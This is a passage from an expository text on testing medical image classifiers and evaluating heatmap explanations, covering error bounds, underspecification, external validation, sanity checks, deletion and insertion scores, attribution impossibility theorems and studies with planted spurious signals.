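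Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that even a real loss of accuracy might be worth accepting, because patients benefit only if doctors interpret the output well. In an invented example, 100 patients have a disease. An opaque classifier detects 95 of them and doctors act on 80% of its alerts, so 76 patients get treatment. An interpretable classifier detects 90 and doctors act on 90% of its alerts, so 81 get treatment. The conclusion depends on doctors responding better to the interpretable system, which they may not do. Grote cites research in which people struggled to notice faults even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

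### What a perfect score establishes

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.001. A classifier with a true error rate above 0.1% would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so 0.1% is called the 95% upper bound. For *n* cases without an error, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.01% would take about 30,000 error-free cases. Most medical classifiers do make errors. With 90 errors in 3,000 cases, an observed rate of 3%, the upper bound is about 3.6%.

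This calculation uses no information about how the classifier works, so the bound holds for opaque models as well as readable ones. That is the main advantage of testing. But the bound depends on two assumptions that medical test sets often violate.

One assumption behind the bound is that the test images are independent. If the 3,000 images came from 600 patients, and the classifier tended to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test would be closer to one with 600 cases. The bound would then be about 0.5%.

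The other assumption is that the test images come from the same source as the images the classifier will later receive. Suppose a hospital's tag matches the diagnosis in 99.95% of its X-rays. A network that used only the tag would have a 22% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 of them. The bound would be correct, since the network's error rate at that hospital is below 0.1%, but the network would be useless at a hospital without tags.

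### Equal scores, different networks

Even a very large test set can also fail to reveal differences between networks. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so repeating it produces a different network. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call it underspecification when one training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out images (images from the same source that weren't used in training). They found that such networks can behave differently under stress tests, which use images chosen or altered to probe a particular weakness.

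In an invented example, a test set contains 2,000 X-rays, half of them from ill patients. The tag matches the diagnosis in all but 20 images, and a true sign of the disease matches it in all but a different 20. Network A follows the sign and network B follows the tag. They disagree on only 40 images, and each is right on 20 of those. Both are 99% accurate, so their scores are no reason to prefer one to the other. At a hospital without tags, A would do as well as before, while B would fail. Erasing the tags from the original 2,000 images would also have revealed the difference.

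Stojnić and colleagues later found similar evidence in their compression experiment, where ordinary accuracy was a poor indicator of how much a network relied on compression. However, their networks learned from differently compressed images, whereas underspecification can arise when the training images are identical.

Because of underspecification, a good test result applies only to the particular network tested. If a company retrains its classifier on the same data and gets the same score, the new version may still depend on different features, so it needs its own stress tests. Developers can use this variation by training several networks and comparing their outputs on images from a new source. Disagreement would show that the training data had left something undecided, even if nobody knew what. But agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the networks might have learned the same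 shortcut.

### Other hospitals and smaller groups

External validation means testing a classifier on images from institutions that supplied none of its training data. Its main advantage is that testers don't have to know the shortcut in advance. A new hospital may have different tags, scanners and ward routines, so a network that relies on any of them may do worse there. The COVID-19 network's poor results on Spanish X-rays were a sign that it might rely on such shortcuts. Yet *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a systematic review, found that only a few of the studies it covered had tested their models on data from other institutions.

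A lower score at a new hospital isn't enough to determine the cause, since the patients may be harder to diagnose or the hospital may label its images differently. A classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as the chest tube, can also keep its score if the shortcut is common everywhere.

The number of hospitals matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose a classifier does well at ten hospitals chosen at random. The formula for error-free tests, with hospitals in place of images, gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of hospitals where it would fail. Adding thousands of patients from the same ten hospitals would not lower that bound. Researchers rarely choose hospitals at random, though. They use those willing to share data, which may resemble one another.

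Subgroup testing checks for failures that an average hides. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst. In the earlier invented example, the rule "tag means ill" was right 95% of the time but missed all 25 ill patients without a tag. Its worst-group accuracy was therefore zero, which a tester could have discovered using only the hospital's own data.

The test needs a record of which images have the tag, and small groups leave the error rate uncertain. If a classifier had diagnosed all 25 of those patients correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for them would still have been about 11%. Dividing 3,000 patients by sex, four age bands and five types of scanner gives 40 groups averaging 75 patients. A perfect score in a group of 75 gives an upper bound of about 4%, compared with 0.1% for the whole set.

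More varied training data could reduce the need for such tests, since a classifier trained under nearly every condition would rarely encounter a new one. Grote reports that computer vision has been catching up with human perception in robustness, mainly because of larger training sets. But medical datasets are usually smaller, partly because privacy rules restrict sharing, and they contain too many possible shortcuts to remove them all.

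The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* calls for external validation, attention to subgroups and prospective validation, which follows patients as they arrive instead of reusing old records. It also treats accuracy, faithful explanations and benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence. Even if a prospective trial shows that patients do better when doctors use a classifier, the classifier could still be relying on which hospital an image came from, so ruling that out requires a direct test.

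### What regulators ask for

US regulation is closer to London's position. Grote, citing the Food and Drug Administration's position in 2022, reports that the agency classes medical machine-learning models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray equipment, and evaluates them through the same process. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, which falls short of Rudin's demand for an interpretable model. In the Act's original text, the high-risk category includes medical devices that need certification by an outside body. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Separate EU rules already cover medical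 devices, and Cinà and colleagues note that these rules regulate how users are trained.

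## Do heatmaps drawn after training show what the classifier used?

Some clinics that use AI to read chest X-rays already rely on heatmaps as a quality check, according to Applied Radiology's *Approach to Demystifying Black Box AI Needs More Work* (2022). A few researchers build networks whose heatmaps are exact by design, but most heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, which a separate program computes after the network is trained. Different programs often produce quite different heatmaps for the same prediction, and a doctor can't tell by looking at them which, if any, shows what the network used.

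### How programs compute heatmaps

The simplest method measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Let *S*(*x*) be the network's score for a class on image *x*, and let *x*ᵢ be the brightness of pixel *i*. The input gradient is

*E*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ,

the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes slightly. The same calculus that adjusts the weights in training gives this number for every pixel at once, and the heatmap usually displays its absolute value.

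Because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, it can be zero for a part of the image that the score depends on. Suppose the "pneumonia" score rises with the brightness *b* of a hospital tag until *b* = 0.5, then stays at 0.5. On an X-ray where *b* = 1, the gradient for the tag is zero, although erasing the tag would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline image *x*′, often entirely black, and the program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image:

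IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

For the tag, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the attribution is 0.5, which is what the tag adds to the score. In general, the attributions for all the pixels add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), a property called completeness. But the result depends on the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets zero attribution, even if the network relies on dark areas of the lung.

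SHAP, a method based on game theory, is also complete. It adds features in many orders, fills in the missing ones with values from other examples, and averages how much adding each feature changes the score. Two other methods modify the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back through the network, which gives much cleaner pictures.

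Grad-CAM extends the class activation maps of Zhou and colleagues to other networks. Let *A*ᵏ be grid *k* in the last convolutional layer, with *Z* positions. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight and adds the grids up:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ and *M* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, the score was a weighted sum of the grids, so the gradient at every position of grid *k* is the weight *w*ₖ, and Grad-CAM gives the original heatmap without its negative values. In networks with more layers after the grids, averaging the gradients is only an approximation. The grids are also small, often 7 by 7, and the program stretches them to the size of the image. Each position draws on a wide area, so a bright patch may not lie over the pixels that mattered.

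Masking methods don't use the network's internal values at all. They hide parts of the image and record what happens to the score. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and hides random selections of them. It then fits a simple formula, *g*(*z*) = *c*₀ + Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, where *z*ⱼ is 1 if patch *j* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The program chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(*z*)(*S*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

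plus a penalty that keeps them small, where π(*z*) gives more weight to versions close to the original image. The coefficients *c*ⱼ become the heatmap.

RISE hides pixels with *N* random masks. If *M*ₙ(*i*) is 1 when mask *n* leaves pixel *i* visible, and *p* is the average share of pixels left visible, the importance of the pixel is

*R*ᵢ = (1/*pN*) Σₙ *S*(*x* ⊙ *M*ₙ) *M*ₙ(*i*),

where *x* ⊙ *M*ₙ is the image with the hidden pixels blacked out. *R*ᵢ is therefore roughly the network's average score when pixel *i* is visible. As Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, point out, masking methods directly measure the effect of changing the image, but they have to run the network many times for a single heatmap.

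### Randomising the network

If a heatmap describes a network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. The tests used a large ImageNet network and smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits.

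The input gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps did not, even when every layer had random weights, and neither did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps together. Someone looking at a Guided Backpropagation heatmap of a bird could not have told whether the network had learned to recognise birds or had learned nothing. The researchers found these heatmaps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

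Integrated Gradients heatmaps still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself appears in the heatmap. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit gets zero whatever the network does.

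In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. A plausible heatmap can therefore come from a network that has learned nothing general about digits.

Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust a method for finding shortcuts, but passing it proves little, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed. One common way to compare heatmaps, structural similarity, includes the factor

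(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both heatmaps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent result. Input gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success. The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too. By structural similarity, its heatmaps for the ImageNet network stayed about as similar as those of Guided Backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass.

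Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap *should* stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the heatmap should leave that pixel dark before and after the randomisation. They kept the lower layers of a network and randomised the rest, then drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, from the top layer down to the pixels. The outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed prominent, while a lake and some grass still showed as irrelevant. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it unchanged, randomising one layer changed many of the class scores only slightly.

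This argument is convincing for the top layers but weaker once the randomisation reaches the bottom layers, where Guided Backpropagation still failed. Even there, some similarity between the heatmaps might be legitimate, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps of a very simple convolutional network mostly trace edges. The test can't distinguish heatmaps that don't depend on the network from heatmaps that correctly show what an untrained network does.

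*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test, meant to repair it. The first reduces the influence of noise by averaging over several samples. The second drops the similarity measures and randomises all the weights at once. It then checks whether the heatmap has become more complex, as an earlier workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023), had proposed. These changes address the problems with noise and partial randomisation, but the test still checks only whether the heatmap depends on the weights, and a heatmap that does can still highlight the wrong pixels.

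### Removing the highlighted pixels

A more direct test is to remove the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. For an image with *N* pixels, the deletion score is

Deletion = (1/*N*) Σₖ *P*(image with its top *k* pixels replaced),

where *P* is the network's probability for the class and *k* runs from 1 to *N*. If the heatmap has found the right pixels, *P* falls quickly, so a low score is good. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the top pixels back, so a high score is good. Researchers save time by replacing many pixels in each step.

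In an invented example, a network relies on a hospital tag to classify an X-ray, which the tester divides into four regions instead of thousands of pixels. The tester removes the regions in the order a heatmap ranks them and averages the resulting probabilities to get the deletion score, where lower is better. One heatmap ranks the tag first, so the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, and the score is about 0.14. Another ranks the lungs first and the tag last, which gives 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.10, and a score of about 0.63. The heatmap that ranks the tag first scores better, although it looks absurd, and no doctor has to judge either heatmap.

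An X-ray with a black rectangle over part of it is unlike anything in the training data, so the rectangle itself may have caused part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.20. Most researchers replace pixels with a blurred copy instead, which makes the image less strange but leaves some of the original information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists three choices that affect the result: how many pixels to replace at once, what to replace them with, and whether to track the probability of the predicted class or the true one.

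The scores are also inconsistent with each other. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes comparisons in which methods that did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, compared several studies' rankings of the same kinds of heatmap and found them inconsistent. When Binder and colleagues covered regions with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and LRP clearly outperformed the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, which is the opposite of the result from randomising the network.

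Deletion and insertion can disagree without either being wrong, because deletion tests whether the prediction needs a region and insertion tests whether the region is enough by itself. Suppose the tag and the shadow in the lungs are each enough to produce a confident "pneumonia". Deleting the tag then has almost no effect, because the shadow is still there, but inserting the tag into a blank image raises the probability at once. A heatmap that ranks the tag first therefore starts poorly on deletion and very well on insertion.

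One way researchers have tried to avoid strange images is remove-and-retrain, a test described in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and trains a new network on what is left, so the network is used to images with missing pixels. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Several popular methods turned out to be hardly better than a random ranking.

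But remove-and-retrain measures how much information the data lose, not what the original network used. In the earlier invented dataset of 1,000 patients, the tag alone gave 95% accuracy and the medical sign gave 90%. Suppose the original network used only the tag, and a perfectly faithful heatmap highlighted it. Once the tags are removed, the new network can learn the medical sign and reach 90%, and this drop of only five points makes the heatmap look unfaithful.

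Other researchers keep the original network. A test called ROAD fills the gaps with values meant to keep the image close to the training data. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) instead multiplies the probability at each step by an estimate of how ordinary the altered image is. Neither fully solves the problem, because a good filling must hide the original region without adding anything that affects the class, and checking this requires some knowledge of what the network responds to.

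High scores are also becoming less informative because developers now aim for them. Schinagl and colleagues trained a second network to draw heatmaps that directly lower the classifier's deletion score and raise its insertion score. They had to remove and restore whole regions during training, partly because working pixel by pixel produced artefacts. Their heatmaps scored better than earlier ones and closely followed the outlines of objects. But because the network was trained to improve these scores, good results on them are weak evidence that the heatmaps are faithful in any other sense.

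*Poly-CAM* (2022) responds to the problems with deletion and insertion by calling visual assessment the gold standard for comparing heatmaps. But people can judge by eye only whether a heatmap is plausible, not whether it shows what the classifier used. Guided Backpropagation produced convincing heatmaps even for networks with random weights.

### Images with a known answer

The test is easier to interpret when researchers control what the network can use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that each contain a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit, so each needed only one of the two objects. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to name, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer it to Guided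 Backpropagation.

This result helps explain the earlier failure. When an image has a single object in the middle, a faithful heatmap and an edge detector may both trace that object, so the heatmaps look alike for a harmless reason. An image with two objects makes the difference visible. The result only partly vindicates Guided Backpropagation, because a method can distinguish two separate objects and still be useless for detecting a shortcut that overlaps the object, such as the traces of a scanner in the lungs.

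FunnyBirds takes this idea further with computer-generated birds. Researchers can remove a beak or a wing and redraw the whole picture, which avoids leaving a black hole in the image. The change in the network's score measures how important that part is, and researchers can compare this with the heatmap. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, note that FunnyBirds covers gradient, CAM and masking methods on both convolutional networks and standard vision transformers. But the birds are artificial. Real photographs have backgrounds, camera traces and textures that don't divide into named parts, and a method that ranks bird parts correctly may do worse with these features.

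In a preprint dated August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 heatmap methods on real images, using eight networks that included a convolutional network and several kinds of transformer. They measured each heatmap's faithfulness, how well it located the object, how stable it was when the image changed slightly, how concentrated it was, and how long it took to compute. This comparison can show whether findings about one kind of network hold for another. It can't identify the correct heatmap, because nobody knows which pixels a network used in a real image.

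Rankings of heatmap methods on convolutional networks didn't carry over reliably to transformers. Grad-CAM assumes that each position in the network's last grid of values corresponds to a place in the image and contributes to the score in a simple way. A transformer repeatedly mixes information between patches, so the value stored at one patch may describe something elsewhere in the image. CAM methods were unstable on transformers in which every patch can exchange information with every other, and they did poorly on a design that replaces the usual attention with a formula that needs less computation. Most evidence in favour of these heatmaps comes from convolutional networks, so a hospital that switches to a transformer shouldn't assume that it still applies.

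The comparison also revealed problems with the measures. CAM methods scored highest for location when the researchers checked whether the heatmap fell inside a box around the object. Checking against exact outlines instead showed that most of that advantage came from the leniency of the boxes. The correlation meant to measure faithfulness barely differed between methods. Attention Rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights across its layers, was very stable but located objects poorly. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a program that drew the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable.

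Even a perfect measure of how well heatmaps locate the object would not establish whether they show what the network used, because it assumes that the network used the object. A faithful heatmap for the horse classifier that relied on the copyright tag would highlight the tag and score very badly.

### Agreement with radiologists

A benchmark from Harvard Medical School, Stanford and New York University has the same limitation. Applied Radiology reported in 2022 that Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared seven popular heatmap methods with human experts on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays. The heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. Rajpurkar concluded that they were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

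Agreement with experts measures a heatmap's plausibility, not its faithfulness. When a heatmap misses a lesion, the benchmark can't show whether the heatmap is wrong about what the network used or correctly shows that the network used something else. Either way, a doctor can't safely use the heatmap to locate disease.

Better agreement would also be hard to interpret, because a network could use both the lesion and the hospital tag and still score well if the heatmap left out the tag.

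### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

The experiments so far leave open the possibility that a better method would solve these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that one large family of methods can't, at least not in general. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and its members have two properties:

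- Completeness: the attributions for all features add up to the score on the image minus the average score on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. A black baseline meets the second condition for any pixel that isn't nearly black. Finally, the theorem assumes that the models considered are flexible enough to behave in the specified ways near the input and follow connected straight lines elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

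Now suppose a user wants to decide, from the attribution alone, whether the score rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. Call the chance of detecting a fall the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly *not* reporting one the specificity, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

whatever rule the user follows. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution provides no guarantee beyond guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the score depends on the feature at all in that neighbourhood, which is what someone looking for a shortcut wants to know.

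An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- *f*(*x*) = *x*.
- *g*(*x*) rises as 1.5*x* until *x* = 0.8, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls with a slope of −1.

At the input, *g* has come down to 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, the same value as *f*. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes between 0 and 1, which gives an attribution of 1 for *f* and 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 for *g*. But if *x* increases from 1 to 1.1, *f* rises to 1.1 while *g* falls to 0.9.

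No other formula that satisfies completeness would distinguish the two models. With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, which is 1 − 0 for both models, whatever their slopes at the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because it makes each feature's attribution in a sum depend only on that feature's own function. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different attributions. A model that matched *f* exactly from 0.8 upwards but scored 0.5 at the baseline would get an attribution of 0.5, while *f* gets 1.

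The input gradient is outside this family and does distinguish *f* from *g*, since it is 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*. But it fails for larger changes. If *x* falls from 1 to 0.6, extrapolating from the gradient predicts that *g* will rise to 1.4, but *g* falls to 0.9. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or RISE either, because neither is complete in this sense, but that isn't evidence that they are reliable.

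This result covers the worst case, and trained networks may rarely behave like *g*. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. They proved that, for one simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested whether heatmap methods could identify which features the score was sensitive to. On three image datasets, Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing, as did the simpler methods (the input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME). On tabular datasets with about ten features, the simpler methods sometimes did much better.

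The image results are limited evidence against heatmaps. The researchers changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and a single pixel rarely has much effect on a classifier. People usually read heatmaps by region, and these experiments don't show how well the methods identify a whole region, such as a tag or a lung.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then run the network on altered inputs until they have the answer. To test whether a network is sensitive to one pixel, for example, the user tries *n* random values of it within a range δ and checks whether the score ever changes by more than ε. This never accuses a network that ignores the pixel. If the score can't change more than *L* times as fast as the pixel, the chance of catching a network that does respond is at least

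1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a chance of 92%. If *L* is 10, a chance of 90% takes 57 runs, and *L* is usually unknown for a deep network. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together. For ten such pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, even when *L* is 1.

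A hospital tag may cover hundreds of pixels, too many for a tester to try every combination of values. She can instead make a few realistic changes to the whole tag, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between X-rays. She loses the mathematical guarantee but learns how the network responds to changes likely to occur in practice. She also has to think of testing the tag. A heatmap might help by drawing her attention to it, but only experiments with users can show how often that happens.

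### Rankings that change with retraining

A more recent impossibility result concerns features correlated with each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers rankings of features by their overall importance across a dataset, and defines three desirable properties. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features. This completeness is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

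They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when retraining can reverse the importance of two features. In the earlier example of height in centimetres and inches, suppose one trained model relies more on centimetres and another relies more on inches. A complete ranking must put one first, say centimetres. A stable ranking must do so for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that relies more on inches.

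The argument is valid, but the definition of stability already contains most of the conclusion. If two models use different features, no single ranking can describe both, so a faithful explanation should change from one model to the other. A hospital checking one particular classifier needs a faithful explanation of it but does not need stability in this sense. The result matters more to someone who wants to draw general conclusions about a disease from the features that one network happened to use.

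The paper's main experiments use tables of data and models made of many small decision trees, not images. In a table of breast cancer measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging each feature's importance over many models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. In that table, the reversal rate was still about 30% after averaging over 25 models. They report a rate of zero for 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so each average may have included the same models.

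The paper shows no sign of peer review. Its title page is dated 22 May 2026, describes all three authors as independent researchers, and names no journal or conference. A proof-checking program called Lean has verified the theorems, which is good evidence that they follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions fit real classifiers. The paper also misdescribes the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, and the theorem is about what follows when a method has both.

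### Deliberate manipulation

All of these tests assume that nobody is trying to make a heatmap misleading. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies that did this, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites others in which imperceptible changes to an image altered its heatmap. The model *g* shows how this is possible. When *x* moves from 0.79 to 0.81, the score barely changes, from 1.185 to 1.19, but the gradient jumps from 1.5 to −1. A deep network has many such jumps in its gradient, so two nearly identical images can get nearly the same score but different gradients. Heatmaps that a vendor supplies for a few images of its choice are therefore weak evidence about its classifier, unless the buyer can compute heatmaps for other images and test them by changing the highlighted regions.

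## Can people use explanations to find a fault they do not already suspect?

A tester who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can edit the tag out and see whether the score changes. Developers hope that heatmaps and similar explanations will alert testers to such faults when they don't already suspect them. In user studies, explanations have helped people notice faults that were easy to see in the pictures they looked at. There is little evidence that explanations help with faults that are hard to see or that don't appear in those pictures.

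### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

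Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME heatmaps and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

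The conditions made the fault unusually easy to find. Twelve students had thought of the snow before they saw a heatmap, and both of the classifier's errors clearly suggested it. No control group looked at the photographs twice without heatmaps, so part of the change may have come from the second look.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a harder test with text. They trained one classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". They trained a second after removing many such words. The first classifier scored higher on ordinary test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online, who weren't experts in machine learning, compared explanations of the two classifiers on a few posts. Most correctly chose the second as the one that would do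 better in the real world.

This is better evidence that explanations can expose a fault that ordinary testing misses, but it may not carry over to images. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, while a highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't show which property of the patch mattered.

### Planting a fault in the training data

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of arthritic knees, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, which a network sorted into five age groups. In each dataset, they added a signal (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of only one class.

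They then checked that the network had learned to use the signal. If *j* is the class that had the signal in training, the spurious score is

*P*(the network answers *j* once the signal is added | it answered something else before).

If a network places 200 untagged hand X-rays outside the "pre-puberty" class, and pasting in the tag moves 180 of them into it, the network's score is 180/200, or 0.90. The researchers counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

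With both kinds of network available, they could compare heatmaps in three ways:

- **Known signal.** They compared the faulty network's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. A high similarity is good.
- **Cause for concern.** They compared the faulty network's heatmap of an image *without* the signal with the sound network's heatmap of the same image. A high similarity is bad, because a user would see nothing unusual.
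- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' heatmaps of an image containing the signal. A high similarity is bad, because the sound network would look faulty.

They measured structural similarity and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

Heatmaps did fairly well on hand X-rays when the signal was a tag in the picture. The known-signal scores were 0.65 for the input gradient, 0.66 for SmoothGrad, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. When the signal was a blurred background, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.21, so none of the methods reliably showed that the network was using the blur. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem with LIME. If a network labels every sepia photograph "retro", hiding patches of the photograph can't reveal that the sepia is the reason.

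The heatmaps also made sound networks look faulty. On dog photographs with a tag, the input-gradient heatmaps had a similarity to the ideal "tag only" heatmap of 0.71 for the faulty networks and 0.76 for the sound ones, so the networks that ignored the tag appeared to rely on it slightly more. Guided Backpropagation was the best method at highlighting a known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores. This is possibly because it resembles an edge detector, and a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

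Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no warning when the images lack the tag. Guided Backpropagation's cause-for-concern score of 0.75 on hand X-rays supports this. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their heatmaps did differ between faulty and sound networks. But a user normally has only one network and can't compare. Two sound networks trained separately would probably also produce somewhat different heatmaps, so a difference isn't necessarily a sign of a fault.

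Even the good results for a known tag are of limited use, because someone who already suspects the tag can measure its effect on the network directly, without a heatmap. They can paste the tag into other images and count how often the network's answer changes, as the researchers did to compute the spurious score.

### Concepts and influential training images

The study also tested two explanations that aren't heatmaps. One was TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user supplies. The user collects images that show the concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and the program finds the direction *v* in the network's internal values that separates them from other images. If *h* is the list of internal values for an image and *S* is the class score, the sensitivity to the concept is

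∇*S*(*h*) · *v*,

the rate at which the score changes as the internal values move in that direction.

When the researchers supplied the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV detected the network's reliance on the tag and the stripes but had difficulty with the blur. When they supplied only the six parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for faulty and sound networks were so similar that a statistical test couldn't distinguish them. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it can't detect reliance on a concept that nobody has supplied.

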